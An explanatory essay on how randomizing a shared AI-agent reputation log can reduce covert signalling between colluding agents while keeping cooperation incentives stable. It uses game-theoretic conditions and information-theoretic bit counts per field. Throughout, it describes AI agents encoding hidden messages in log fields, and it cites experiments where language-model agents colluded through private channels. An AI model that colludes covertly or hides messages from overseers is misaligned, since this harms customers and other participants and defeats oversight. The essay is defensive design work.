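# Randomizing a shared agent log: how far covert signalling can be cut before reputation fails

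## What a shared agent log is for, and how it can carry hidden messages

A shared agent log is a record of past actions that every participant in a system of AI agents can read. The agents are programs, usually built on large language models, that buy, sell and delegate work for different owners. Most of their dealings are with strangers, and the log lets them check how a stranger has behaved before. An agent that treats others well can expect decent treatment in return, because its next partner can see whether it has cheated.

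The same entries can also carry messages that have nothing to do with reputation. Two agents that want to coordinate against the rest can agree beforehand on what certain harmless-looking choices mean, so that one makes the choices and the other reads them in the log. A designer can make this harder by making the entries less precise or adding randomness to them, but this also makes the record of good conduct less reliable. Past some point, the record no longer gives agents a reason to behave well. Finding that point is partly a problem in game theory, which covers the incentives, and partly one in information theory, which covers the hidden messages. Nobody appears to have measured both on a single log.

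Logs of this kind already exist. ERC-8004, a protocol that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, includes a public registry where clients leave feedback about agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the registry on three blockchains until mid-May and counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records. Each record holds a score, its number of decimal places and two free-form tags naming what it measures. The record is published with the address of the rated service and a link to a longer file. By 1 September the registry had received 505,567 pieces of feedback from only 21,872 addresses, according to a revised version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025).

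The registry is currently a poor source of trust. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as showing coordinated "Sybil" behaviour, in which one party poses as many. The median cost of making or ruining a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Randomizing a log cannot correct false entries, so the theory of reputation that follows assumes honest entries, which ERC-8004 cannot yet guarantee. The free-form tags are a separate worry because they can hold any text, including hidden messages.

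### A marketplace with five fields per entry

In a simpler marketplace, with invented numbers, agents sell one another small jobs. In each round the operator matches a seller with a buyer it will probably never meet again, and the buyer pays in advance. The seller then decides whether to spend extra computing time checking the work. The check costs the seller c = 1 and is worth b = 3 to the buyer, so b/c = 3. After every round an agent stays in the market with probability 0.99, so it lasts 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 rounds on average.

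When the job is over, the operator adds an entry with five fields to the log.

| Field | Possible values | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2 (helped, refused) | The seller's decision about the check |
| Recipient's standing | 2 (good, bad) | The buyer's own record, and the seller only if it can pick its buyers |
| Task label | 16 | The seller |
| Last digit of the price | 10 | The seller |
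| Minute of posting | 60 | The seller |

That allows 2 × 2 × 16 × 10 × 60 = 38,400 different entries if every combination is possible. A reader who only wants to know whether the seller is trustworthy needs to tell very few of them apart.

### Why a record makes strangers help

The seller's decision is a donation game, the standard model in this field, in which a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. If the game is played only once, the seller does best by refusing, which saves it 1 and loses it nothing. But if everyone refuses, everyone ends up with nothing, whereas an agent that sells once and buys once among helpful agents gains b − c = 2.

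A shared agent log lets third parties learn what happened between two agents. Indirect reciprocity, in which I help you and somebody else helps me, depends on this information. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) contrast indirect reciprocity with direct reciprocity, in which the same two agents meet repeatedly and can repay each other in kind. They trace economists' interest in indirect reciprocity to the growth of one-off dealings between anonymous partners, including online auctions.

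Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that if only the two parties to each donation game see what the donor did, universal refusal is the only equilibrium, even when the game never ends. If everyone can see the history, cooperation is also an equilibrium, provided agents care enough about the future. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium too, so a shared log makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

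How agents use the log depends on their social norm. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) divides a norm into an action rule, which prescribes whom to help, and an assessment rule, which turns the donor's behaviour into a new rating of good or bad. In the paper's model the ratings are public, so all agents agree on who is good. Three norms show how much the assessment rule can vary, even though under all three the seller should help good buyers and refuse bad ones.

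| What the seller did | Rating under image scoring | Rating under simple standing | Rating under stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good buyer | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good buyer | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad buyer | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad buyer | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring has a well-known defect. It judges only the outcome, so a seller that punishes a bad buyer by refusing it becomes bad itself. Simple standing and stern judging avoid this by treating refusal of a bad buyer as justified. Both belong to the "leading eight", a family of norms under which nearly everyone helps and no rare deviant strategy can spread. As Glynatsi and colleagues summarize the family, good agents stay good by helping good agents, refusing a good agent makes the refuser bad, a good agent can refuse a bad one without harm to its standing, and a bad agent can regain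 its standing by helping a good one.

To judge whether a refusal was justified, though, a reader must know whether the buyer deserved it, which depends on how the buyer treated others, which depends on what those others deserved, and so on back. Nowak and Sigmund identify this regress as the problem with justified refusal. A published rating ends this regress, because the buyer's standing at the time of the deal already sums up everything earlier that matters. The marketplace log therefore has a field for the recipient's standing. None of the three norms uses the task label, the price digit or the minute.

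Language-model agents may need more than two fields in a shared log. Zhu and colleagues gave agents a public gossip log in which witnesses wrote free-text judgements in one of five tones, from approving to harsh. Agents with the log cooperated consistently more than agents without gossip. A bare good-or-bad signal could not fully replace the free text, which the researchers think is because the text gives context about what counts as acceptable. But free text is also about the worst thing a designer could publish if the aim is to keep hidden messages out.

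### Lampson's bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic treatment of hidden messages. It describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program cannot leak it to the program's owner. Blocking files and direct messages is not enough, because the owner must receive a copy of the bill. A program that charges 104.37 for a job worth roughly 104 can use the cents to encode something about the customer. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it takes more drastic measures.

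One such measure, which Lampson called masking, is to let the customer calculate the bill. The service can accept the figure or turn the job down, but it can't choose the cents. Where masking is too burdensome and the customer can tolerate some leakage, Lampson advised putting a bound on the channel's capacity. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) summarizes Lampson's advice as reducing a covert channel's capacity as far as usefulness permits if the channel can't be removed. He adds that when the programs are capable AI agents, a smaller leak does not necessarily mean less harm.

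The meaning of "covert channel" has broadened slightly since 1973. Lampson used "covert" only for channels not meant to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the machine's load, and classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Schroeder de Witt also calls the hidden use of the bill a covert channel. In this wider sense, a covert channel is any way to send information through something not meant to carry messages. An agent log offers many such channels, since it has five fields and everyone gets a copy.

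Masking works for part of the marketplace log. The operator can set the price by a formula and choose the minute of posting, so that neither field depends on the seller. It cannot do the same for the outcome, because an outcome field that did not depend on what the seller did would be useless as a record of the seller's conduct.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether language-model agents would use such a channel. The experimenters gave pairs of agents a private channel. The pair's advantage over the other agents rose with 11 of 19 models when the prompt did not tell them to collude, and with 15 of 19 when it told the pair to maximize its own joint reward. The prompted result is fairly clear evidence that a channel is enough for agents to collude when they are prompted to. The unprompted result is close to the half or so expected by chance if the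 channel made no difference. The experimenters also say they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Lampson spoke of bits, and three quantities from information theory make the term exact. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

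A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. Because the call might be wrong, hearing it still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the call conveys about 0.53 bits.

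Capacity is what mutual information becomes when the sender is trying. The friend no longer tosses the coin but sets it down, choosing how often to show heads so as to get as much through as possible:

C = max I(X;Y), where the maximum runs over every choice of p(x).

When one call in ten is wrong, the capacity is 0.53 bits per call, which the friend reaches by showing heads half the time. A friend who had to show heads nine times in ten would get only about 0.21 bits per call through (calculated with the same error rate). A seller that has to help most of its good buyers in order to keep its standing is in much the same position, so a colluder with a reputation to protect may not reach the full capacity of the outcome field.

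Capacity is a rate at which reliable communication is possible only over long runs. By combining many unreliable calls in a suitable code, a sender can make the chance of a misunderstanding as small as it likes, as long as it sends no faster than C. An average agent in the marketplace lives for a hundred rounds and makes one call in each, so at 0.53 bits per call it could send at most about 53 bits. In practice it would send somewhat fewer, because codes that short are not perfectly efficient. Schroeder de Witt likewise describes the general bound on the worst-case leak as the capacity multiplied by the number of messages.

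Noise slows a colluder down but doesn't stop it. Lampson observed that when a program signals through its effect on the machine's speed, a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect, as long as it isn't zero. In the coin example, capacity reaches zero only when the calls are wrong exactly half the time, and then an honest listener learns nothing from them either.

### Three things to do to an entry

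In one marketplace entry, the seller helped, the buyer was in good standing, the task label was "translation", the price ended in 7, and the entry was posted at 38 minutes past the hour. The seller earns a good rating under all three norms in the table above.

**Coarsening** merges values of a field, or removes the field, so that fewer choices are visible. The operator might sort the 16 task labels into four groups of four, with translation, editing and two others under "language work", and delete the price digit and the minute. The published entry would then show only the outcome "helped", a good buyer and language work. The same original always gives the same published entry, and readers know exactly which distinctions they have lost. A colluder can still send messages by choosing among the remaining values.

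**Flip noise** reverses the good or bad rating with a fixed probability μ. If μ = 0.05, the seller's well-earned good rating appears as "bad" one time in twenty. More generally, write R for the probability that the norm would assign a good rating. Glynatsi and colleagues give the probability that a good rating actually results as

(1 − μ)R + μ(1 − R).

An action that certainly deserves a good rating gets one with probability 0.95, and an action that deserves a bad rating still gets a good one with probability 0.05. They treat μ as the rate at which assessors make mistakes, whereas a designer would add the errors on purpose, but the formula is the same. The noisy rating has to replace the true outcome in the log. If the log still lists that outcome next to the buyer's standing, anyone who knows the norm can work out the true rating and ignore the noisy one.

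Under **subsampling**, the operator publishes each entry with a fixed probability q. With q = 0.8, about one entry in five never appears, and the operator must decide what readers see instead. Suppose the seller had a bad rating before this job and this job's entry is dropped. Under a carry-forward rule, the seller keeps its last published rating, so it stays "bad" even though it helped. Under an unknown rule, readers see the seller as having no known rating.

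Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, model both situations, which they call "incomplete observation" and "reputation fading". In their fading model, a rating goes missing when a donor looks up the recipient rather than when the recipient earns it. They show that the two timings are equivalent for norms that judge a donor only by its action and the recipient's standing, so the model also covers an operator that withholds the entry at the start. They find that the choice of rule changes the conditions under which cooperation survives.

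### The design problem

Call the operator's whole procedure W: whatever mixture of coarsening, flipping and dropping turns the true entry X into the published entry Y. Every W has a capacity C(W), the most that a colluding seller could send through the published log per entry. Every W also either does or does not leave agents with a reason to help. The least accurate log at which cooperation is still each agent's best reply, under a given norm, is the reputation floor. The designer's task is then

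minimize C(W), subject to W staying at or above the reputation floor.

An empty log has a capacity of zero, but it falls below the floor because it leaves agents with the outcome that Zhu and colleagues prove for the case where nobody else can see what they did. The full five-field log contains all the information a norm needs if its entries are honest, but it also lets the seller send hidden messages through every field the seller controls. The interesting designs lie between these two. Which of them are admissible depends on the norm, because a norm that ignores a field works just as well after the operator deletes it.

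The minimum capacity for hidden messages can never be zero in a working reputation system. A seller has a reason to help a good buyer only if helping changes the seller's chances of a good rating. If it does, the published rating depends statistically on what the seller chose to do, and a partner who reads the rating learns something about that choice. The practical question is how small this capacity can get. Bits are also an imperfect measure of the damage, since Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents can use even a single bit to convey whichever fact does the most harm.

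## How accurate the log must be for cooperation to hold

When the operator matches a seller with a buyer in good standing, the seller immediately loses c = 1 if it checks the work. Checking also raises the seller's chance of a good rating, which will bring it help when it is the buyer. Checking is worthwhile only if it raises that chance enough and a good rating is valuable enough. Randomizing the log can reduce either the increase in that chance or the value of a good rating.

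### The condition for helping

Let R(G,C) be the probability that a seller ends up with a good rating after helping a good buyer, and R(G,D) the probability after refusing one. C and D stand for "cooperate" and "defect", the field's words for helping and refusing. Let Δv be the value of a good rating, meaning how much more an agent with a good rating can expect to earn from then on than an agent with a bad one. Taking the prospects of a badly rated agent as zero, a seller that helps can expect R(G,C)Δv − c, and a seller that refuses can expect R(G,D)Δv. So helping pays when

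[R(G,C) − R(G,D)]Δv > c.

The norm tells the seller to refuse a bad buyer, so there the inequality has to point the other way:

[R(B,C) − R(B,D)]Δv < c.

Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a norm of this kind is evolutionarily stable exactly when both inequalities hold. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, a rare agent that acts differently earns strictly less. The proof needs to cover only agents that act differently, because ratings are public and one agent that judges others differently can't change them. This assumption fits a marketplace where the operator does the rating.

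Under simple standing and stern judging, Δv equals b. In the model of Glynatsi and colleagues, an agent is a recipient in half of its rounds and a donor in the other half. As a recipient, it gains b from a good rating and keeps the rating. As a donor, it gets a new rating that doesn't depend on the old one. So Δv = ½(b + Δv), which gives Δv = b. If the log is perfectly accurate, helping a good buyer always earns a good rating and refusing never does, so the condition becomes b > c.

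Image scoring passes the test for good buyers but fails it for bad ones. Helping a bad buyer also gives the seller a good rating instead of a bad one, so the seller gains b − c by helping a buyer it should refuse. But if sellers help everybody, a good rating brings no advantage. Glynatsi and colleagues discuss a repaired version, "Generous Scoring", which gives a refusal a good rating with probability 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b], where μ is the flip rate. With b/c = 3 and μ = 0.05, 63% of refusals would have to be rated good before the noise is applied (calculated from their formula). Helping and refusing then have the same payoff, so agents have no incentive to follow the norm or to break it.

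Universal refusal passes the test at every level of accuracy, because Δv is zero when nobody helps anybody.

### Wrong ratings

Flip noise narrows the gap between the two probabilities. A seller that helps a good buyer now gets a good rating with probability 1 − μ, and one that refuses gets it with probability μ. The gap falls from 1 to 1 − 2μ, so helping pays when

(1 − 2μ)b > c.

In the marketplace, b/c = 3, so 1 − 2μ must exceed 1/3, which requires μ to be below 1/3. Sellers would still do better by helping even if an operator reversed three ratings in ten.

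But a real log already contains errors before the operator adds any. An implementation error, with probability μ_i, occurs when a seller means to help and fails, perhaps because it runs out of computing time. A perception error, with probability ε_DC, occurs when a refusal passes for help, perhaps because the seller faked the report of its check. With all three errors present, Glynatsi and colleagues derive the condition

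b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μ_i)(1 − ε_DC)].

Each factor shrinks the gap between the rating a seller gets for trying to help and the rating it gets for refusing. Refusing damages the rating less if refusals sometimes pass for help, and trying to help improves it less if help sometimes fails. Failed help also saves the seller the cost c and denies the buyer the benefit b, but these two effects scale b and c equally and cancel out.

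Existing errors therefore leave less room for deliberate noise. If one in ten attempts to help fails and one in ten refusals is mistaken for help, the ceiling on μ in the marketplace falls from 0.333 to 0.294, by the same formula.

This formula is exact for only two of the leading eight norms, simple standing and stern judging. Glynatsi and colleagues checked it numerically by comparing each norm with all 15 alternative ways of acting, and the results matched the formula. The two norms share a threshold because they differ only in how they judge a seller that helps a bad buyer.

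Stern judging has a strong record in evolutionary models. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that it emerged from natural selection and mutation in a model with selection at several levels. It tolerates no more noise than simple standing, so its record must have another explanation. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that agents lose more by deviating from it. When they set all three error rates at 10%, the average loss from deviating was larger under stern judging than under simple standing. An operator choosing between the two norms might prefer stern judging for this reason, especially if its agents respond only to large incentives.

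The other six norms also take the seller's own standing into account, which makes Δv depend on how many agents are currently in good standing. One of them, "Staying", tolerated errors best in the numerical tests. It resembles simple standing, except that a bad agent that meets another bad agent stays bad whatever it does. A bad rating is therefore harder to lose, and a good one is worth more. With b/c = 3 and no errors except flips, Staying tolerates μ up to about 0.353 (calculated from the general formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues). That is only slightly more than 1/3, so changing the norm lets the operator add little extra noise.

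Noise also reduces how much agents help well before it destroys their incentive to help. Under simple standing and stern judging, each new rating is wrong with probability μ if flips are the only error and everyone follows the norm. At any time, a share μ of agents is therefore in bad standing through no fault of their own. Sellers refuse these agents, so the share of requests granted is 1 − μ. The last two columns below are calculated for the marketplace, assuming each agent buys once and sells once per round.

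| Flip rate μ | Requests granted | Average gain per agent per round | Net gain from helping a good buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | No stable cooperation | 0 | Negative |

The amount of help falls gradually and then collapses at μ = 1/3. Sellers still grant two requests in three just below that value, but their best reply just above it is to refuse everyone. An operator who raised the noise step by step and watched only the volume of help would get little warning. The last column gives better warning because it shows how small a miscalculation or rise in costs would make sellers stop helping.

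### Missing entries

Subsampling creates a different problem, since the ratings that do appear are correct. Under the carry-forward rule, Kim and Murase find, dropping entries leaves the condition for cooperation unchanged. Suppose the operator publishes one entry in ten. A seller's decision to help then has only a tenth of its former chance of affecting its rating. But whatever rating the seller does get will last ten times as long, because nine out of ten later entries also go missing. In general the chance of an update falls by a factor q, while the value of a good rating rises from Δv to Δv/q. Their product is the same as before:

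q[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] × Δv/q = [R(G,C) − R(G,D)]Δv.

Kim and Murase prove that the cancellation also holds for norms that depend on the donor's own standing. Under those norms, a missed observation leaves the donor's rating unchanged. This slows every change in the population's ratings by the same factor, so the share of good agents and the amount of cooperation settle at the same levels as before.

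The unknown rule doesn't have this compensation, because a withheld entry also blanks out the seller's old rating. Kim and Murase look for norms under which everyone ends up helping. Such norms must tell agents to help partners whose rating is unknown, because otherwise a share 1 − q of all requests would go unmet. But this also protects cheats. A bad rating now costs its holder b only when it is visible, which happens with probability q, so cooperation requires

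q·b > c.

With b/c = 3, the operator must publish more than one entry in three. It must also give a bad rating to any seller that refuses a buyer with a blank record. Otherwise, no seller would have a reason to help such a buyer.

If the operator instead told sellers to refuse buyers with blank records, fewer buyers would get help, and the refusals would hurt honest agents and cheats equally. A good rating would still be worth b more than a bad one only when the rating was visible, so the threshold would stay at q·b > c. This follows from the same payoff comparison, although Kim and Murase don't consider the case because they require full cooperation.

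The distinction also explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, cite an older condition for image scoring, q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing someone's reputation. That is the same threshold as under the unknown rule. In their own model, q affects only how quickly ratings settle, because an observer who misses an action keeps its earlier opinion, which amounts to carrying the rating forward.

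Lee and colleagues let ratings and help take any value between 0 and 1, which is closer to the numerical scores in ERC-8004 than a good-or-bad label is. Their condition for cooperation is

b/c > (1 − A_x)/(A_y·B_y).

A_y measures how strongly a donor's rating responds to how much the donor helps, and B_y measures how strongly a recipient's rating affects how much agents help it. A_x measures how much of the donor's old rating carries over into the new one. For the leading eight, A_x = 0 and A_y = B_y = 1, so the condition is again b > c. If an operator made ratings half as responsive to conduct (A_y = 1/2), b/c would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. This result is weaker than the one for good-or-bad ratings because it covers only small departures from the norm, in a population where everyone starts with a full rating and helps fully.

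Kim and Murase conjecture that their cancellation extends to graded ratings. The cancellation depends on all readers seeing the same rating, because readers who miss different entries come to disagree about who is good.

### When agents leave the market

Kim and Murase recommend keeping q from getting too small, but they don't say how small is too small. They assume that agents play forever, and under that assumption the carry-forward result would let the operator publish only one entry in a million. But a real agent may leave before its next published entry, and a badly rated agent that expects to leave soon has little reason to restore its rating.

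A floor can be calculated for the marketplace. The derivation that follows is new and doesn't come from any of the papers. It uses simple standing or stern judging and assumes that all agents follow the norm, that the ratings themselves are correct, and that events in each round happen in this order:

1. The agent buys, and receives b if its current rating is good.
2. It sells, and decides whether to pay c to help.
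3. The operator publishes the sale with probability q. If it doesn't, the agent's old rating carries forward.
4. The agent stays for another round with probability w.

A good rating at the start of a round is worth b in that round. It is worth something in the next round only if the agent stays and the operator doesn't publish the sale, because a published sale replaces the old rating. So

Δv = b + w(1 − q)Δv, which gives Δv = b/[1 − w(1 − q)].

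Helping a good buyer makes a difference only if the operator publishes the sale and the agent is still there afterwards. The expected gain is therefore q·w·Δv, and it must exceed c:

q·w·b/[1 − w(1 − q)] > c.

Solving for q gives the subsampling floor:

q > (1 − w)/[w(b/c − 1)].

With w = 0.99 and b/c = 3, the floor is 0.01/(0.99 × 2), or about 0.005. As w approaches 1, the floor falls to zero, which agrees with Kim and Murase's result for agents that never leave. If the operator publishes everything, the condition reduces to w·b > c, so an agent that is likely to leave before it benefits from a good rating still won't cooperate to earn one.

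The exact floor depends on the timing. In the model of Glynatsi and colleagues, each agent is equally likely to be a buyer or a seller in each round, and the same reasoning gives a floor twice as high, about 0.01. With either timing, sellers would still have a reason to help if the log lost 98% of its entries.

Flip noise can be added to the same calculation. It multiplies the gain from helping by 1 − 2μ, so the floor becomes

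q > (1 − w)/{w[(1 − 2μ)b/c − 1]}.

Under the unknown rule, a rating matters only for the agent's next purchase, and the corresponding condition is q·w·(1 − 2μ)b > c. The next table gives both floors for w = 0.99 and b/c = 3.

| Flip rate μ | Lowest q, carry-forward rule | Lowest q, unknown rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.051 | 0.84 |

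At low noise, the operator needs to publish less than a sixtieth as many entries under the carry-forward rule as under the unknown rule. As noise increases, the operator can drop fewer entries. At μ = 0.30, the carry-forward rule requires the operator to publish about ten times as many entries as it does with no noise.

Running a market at q = 0.005 would be unwise, though. At that rate about two agents in three would leave without a single published sale, so most would keep whatever rating they arrived with. The incentive would come from a small chance of a very large reward, since a good rating would be worth about 200 times the cost of a check. A language-model agent may not respond to such odds as a perfectly calculating agent would. The derivation also assumes that an agent with a bad rating can't return under a new name. If new names are cheap, as they are on ERC-8004, agents have a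 reason to abandon bad ratings, and changing q can't fix that.

### Five kinds of inaccuracy, and whether punishment helps

Kim and Murase compare the two kinds of missing information with the three kinds of error. The table below adds the limits for b/c = 3, calculated from their conditions. Each limit assumes that only one kind of inaccuracy is present and that agents never leave.

| Inaccuracy | What goes wrong | Condition for cooperation | Limit at b/c = 3 | Costly punishment |
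|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete observation | An action goes unrecorded and the old rating stays | b > c | Any q above 0 | Not necessary |
| Reputation fading | The rating becomes "unknown" | q·b > c | q > 1/3 | Effective |
| Assessment error | The rating flips | (1 − 2μ)b > c | μ < 1/3 | Ineffective |
| Implementation error | Intended help fails | (1 − μ_i)b > c | μ_i < 2/3 | Ineffective |
| Perception error | A refusal passes for help | (1 − ε_DC)b > c | ε_DC < 2/3 | Effective |

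Costly punishment gives the donor a third option besides helping and refusing. It pays α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. If agents punish bad recipients instead of merely refusing them, a bad rating costs its holder b + β instead of b. The threat is larger, so it can work with a less accurate log. Under the unknown rule, the condition becomes

q(b + β) > max{c, α}.

Kim and Murase illustrate this with α/c = 0.5 and β/c = 4. At those values, the marketplace operator could lower q from 1/3 to 1/7. The threat would also not reduce anyone's payoff in their model, because ratings there can go missing but are never wrong. When everybody follows the norm, nobody has a bad rating, so nobody has to punish. Perception errors don't lead to punishment either, because they only make an agent look better than it was.

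Flip noise is different because it gives bad ratings to agents that did nothing wrong. Punishment still widens the range in which the norm is stable. With the same α and β, the ceiling on μ rises from 1/3 to 3/7, or about 0.43. But a share μ of agents is now always in line for undeserved punishment, and the average payoff falls to

(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β).

In the marketplace this drops below zero when μ exceeds about 0.31. For μ between 1/3 and 3/7, the range where punishment would rescue the norm, agents would be worse off than if nobody helped anyone (calculated from Kim and Murase's formulas). Implementation errors cause the same problem, since an honest seller whose check fails gets a bad rating and then a penalty.

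So punishment doesn't let an operator add more flip noise, at least at these values. It would let the operator withhold more entries under the unknown rule, but carrying ratings forward allows far more withholding without punishment. Punishment would also give sellers a third visible action, which could let them send more hidden messages through the log.

### Records that count only an agent's own defections

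Under every norm that has passed the test so far, a seller's rating depends partly on its buyer's standing. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, study a simpler record that contains only the number of times an agent has defected, without recording whom it defected against or why.

In this model, agents play a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g, where g is the temptation to cheat, and the cooperator gets −l, where l is the loss from being cheated. Each agent has a count that starts at zero and rises by one with each defection. Because of noise, an act of cooperation sometimes adds one too. An agent is in good standing while its count is below a tolerance K, and two agents cooperate only if both are in good standing.

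The tolerance K can't be too low, because an agent's count of recorded defections never goes down. An agent that cooperates for 100 rounds with a 5% noise rate collects about five false defections, so a tolerance of one or two would leave nearly every agent that stayed that long in bad standing. Clark and colleagues give an example with short-lived agents, which survive each round with probability 0.8, and a noise rate of 2%. If everyone follows the rule with K = 1, only about 25% of agents are in good standing in the long run. With K = 2, the share can settle at nearly 99% if everyone starts with a clean record, or at about 65% if everyone starts with a bad one.

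K also cannot be too high. An agent with a clean record and a large tolerance can cheat many times before it risks its standing, so the record gives it no reason to behave. Such an agent will stay honest only if the share of agents in good standing is greater than g.

Agents that are one defection away from losing their good standing impose a further limit. When such an agent meets a partner in bad standing, the rule requires it to defect and so lose its own standing. It may prefer to cooperate and accept the loss l. This temptation grows with the number of good partners in the population, because good standing is then worth more. Clark and colleagues show that, when lives are long and noise is small, the rule holds only if the share of agents in good standing is at most l/(1 + l).

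The share must therefore lie between g and l/(1 + l), which is possible only if

g < l/(1 + l).

When this holds, a suitable K can bring the share of cooperators as close as desired to l/(1 + l), which is about 71% when g = 0.5 and l = 2.5. These equilibria also resist small invasions. In one simulation, Clark and colleagues introduced agents that used K = 1 into a population that used K = 5, at a share of 5%. The newcomers did well at first by defecting against cooperators, but their counts rose quickly and they died out.

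The donation game fails the condition. The check costs the seller the same whatever the buyer does, so g and l both equal c/(b − c). In the marketplace both are 0.5, which is more than l/(1 + l) = 1/3. A different tolerance wouldn't help. Clark and colleagues prove that when g is at least as large as l, universal defection is the only strict equilibrium such records allow.

The argument starts with two agents that have the same record. If they cooperate with each other, cooperating with a cooperator must be worthwhile for any agent with that record. Since g is at least l, cooperating with a defector must be worthwhile too, so agents with that record cooperate with everybody. If the two defect against each other, the same reasoning shows that agents with that record defect against everybody. Either way, nobody's behaviour depends on the partner's record, so an agent gains nothing by keeping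 its own record clean.

A bare count could work in a market where an agent gains much less by cheating a cooperative partner than it loses by being cheated. This might be so if checking took the seller little work when the buyer had described the job honestly and a lot when it hadn't. In the current marketplace, though, the operator has to consider the buyer's standing when it rates the seller, whether or not the log shows that standing in a separate field.

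## Counting the hidden bits in each field and removing those reputation does not use

Before adding flip noise, the operator should delete any field that no rating depends on. This removes hidden bits from the log and, unlike flip noise, doesn't weaken a seller's reason to help a good buyer. To count the hidden bits, the operator lists every part of an entry that a seller can influence, counts the values the seller could choose for each, and adds up the base-2 logarithms of those counts. The operator then checks whether the norm uses each field to rate anyone.

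### Counting the choices

If a seller can freely choose among N values for a field, that field can carry up to log₂ N bits, because each value can stand for a different message. The total number of combinations is the product of the number of choices in each field, so the bits add. The table gives the total for the invented marketplace, assuming that sellers can pick their buyers.

| Field | Values | Bits | Do simple standing and stern judging use it? | Bits left if the operator removes unused fields |
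|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2 | 1.0 | Yes | 1 |
| Recipient's standing | 2 | 1.0 | Yes | 1 (0 if the operator assigns buyers) |
| Task label | 16 | 4.0 | No | 0 |
| Last digit of the price | 10 | 3.3 | No | 0 |
| Minute of posting | 60 | 5.9 | No | 0 |
| Whole entry | 38,400 | 15.2 | | 2 (1 if the operator assigns buyers) |

A seller can send the full 15.2 bits only if it can use every combination equally often without consequences. A buyer might complain if the seller labelled a translation job as image editing. If only four of the 16 labels are plausible for a given job, the label carries at most 2 bits instead of 4. But unless somebody checks the labels, the operator should count all 16.

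The count can also miss choices that nobody thinks of as fields. If the entry names the buyer, and the seller can pick from 1,000 buyers, the name adds about 10 bits. Showing the buyer's standing instead of its name cuts this to 1 bit. If the seller writes the entry itself, it can put the five fields in any of 120 orders, which adds 6.9 bits. The ERC-8004 registry leaves similar choices open. A reviewer can record a score of 87 with no decimal places, or as 870 with one, and a tag of ten lower-case letters could hold 47 bits. All these bit counts are calculated on the assumption that choices are free and equally likely.

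How much a smaller count helps depends on the message. Suppose a seller wants to leak a customer's 128-bit encryption key. This takes nine entries at 15.2 bits per entry but 128 entries at 1 bit, and the average agent lasts only 100 rounds. A yes-or-no message, such as whether to raise prices tomorrow, takes one entry at either rate. Schroeder de Witt states that, against capable agents that share enough background knowledge, reducing capacity limits the harm only if the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could pass on.

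### Why reputation loses nothing, and where the removal must stop

Under simple standing and stern judging, the label, the price digit and the minute have no effect on a seller's rating. Deleting them does not change the chance of a good rating after each action or the value of having one, so both conditions for a stable norm hold in the same cases as before. The operator removes 13.2 bits this way and can still add as much noise as before.

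Agents might want the deleted fields for reasons other than reputation. A buyer that needs a translator, for example, may care whether the seller has translated before. The operator can then coarsen a field instead of deleting it. Sorting the 16 labels into four equal groups lets buyers see the general kind of work but leaves 2 hidden bits.

The two remaining fields carry 2 bits if sellers pick their buyers. If the operator assigns buyers at random, the seller can't influence the buyer's standing, so the seller chooses only 1 bit of the entry, which still shows both fields. Alternatively, the operator can apply the norm itself and publish only the rating. Under simple standing, only refusing a good buyer earns a bad rating, so readers can't distinguish the other three combinations of outcome and standing, and even a seller that picks its buyers is limited to 1 bit. But readers can then no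 longer check the ratings and have to trust the operator.

Discarding the buyer's standing before the seller is rated removes too much. The rating could then depend only on whether the seller helped, so helping a good buyer would improve it by the same amount as helping a bad one. To give sellers a strict reason to help good buyers and refuse bad ones, that improvement has to be worth more than c when the buyer is good and less than c when the buyer is bad. The same amount can't be both, so no norm that rates sellers only on the outcome can give them that strict reason. This follows directly from the two conditions of Glynatsi and colleagues, whose Generous Scoring avoids the problem only by leaving agents indifferent between helping and refusing.

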